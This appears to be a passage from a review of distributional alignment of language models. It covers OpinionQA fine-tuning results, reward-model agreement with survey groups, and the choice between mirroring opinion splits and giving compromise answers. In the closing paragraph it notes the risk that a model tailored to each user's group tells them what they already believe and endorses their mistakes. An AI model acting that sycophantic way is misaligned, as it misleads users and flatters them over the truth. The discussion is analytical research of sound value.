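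In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the answer shares in OpinionQA, which has 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. The original model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 across the dataset, and the fine-tuned model's was 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. But temperature scaling alone lowered the original model's distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement might come from correcting the model's overall confidence, not from better knowledge of what people think.

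Results were much worse when the model had to produce its own short answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. After training, the average total variation on unseen questions was 0.67, only 0.07 lower than before, and on about 20% of questions none of the model's answers matched any that the people surveyed gave.

An average can also hide failures on the most divided questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) therefore reports separate results for questions where no answer has more than 60% support. Ordinary prompting put too much probability on one answer to these questions.

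*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied survey distances to seven reward models by turning each possible answer's score $r$ into a probability proportional to $e^r$. Agreement with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the order of the answers. Elle's comparison between groups is more informative. On OpinionQA, the seven models tended to agree more closely with the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

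The distance between a model's answers and survey responses measures fit to preference data only if the survey and the preference data record the same thing. A person who strongly opposes immigration may still prefer a chatbot that explains both sides. A model that learned this preference correctly would give answers far from the person's survey response, because the survey recorded the person's opinion and not the kind of answer they wanted from a chatbot.

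### Reproducing disagreement or finding common ground

Reproducing the spread of opinion makes the most sense when a model stands in for a population, such as when researchers use one to try out survey questions. It also makes sense for creative work, where users benefit from variety. Minority views would then appear some of the time, even if they never won a majority in any comparison.

The case for matching the population's split of opinion is weak for factual questions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a population in which 10% of people believe the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced this split would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and each user would see only one position. The paper favors a single answer that covers the relevant positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats covering the defensible views as a separate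 goal from matching how common each view is. Even Halpern and colleagues, who designed pairwise calibration, don't want a model to mirror the population on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

Ranking responses by average wins favors those that few people object to, and critics usually complain that this rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. Whether this is a problem depends on how much people like the compromise. Suppose two opposed groups each value their own favorite (A or C) at 1, the other group's favorite at 0 and the compromise, B, at $v$. Always answering B gives everyone $v$, while answering A half the time and C half the time gives everyone an average of 0.5. The compromise is better on average if $v$ is above 0.5, but one comparison per person may not be enough to tell whether it is.

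A model that knew each user's group could do better than either by giving each group its favorite, for an average of 1. Brodkey and colleagues' method relies on this advantage. The danger is that users hear only what their group already believes. In the sycophancy example, the model would endorse the mistake when talking to the people who make it.
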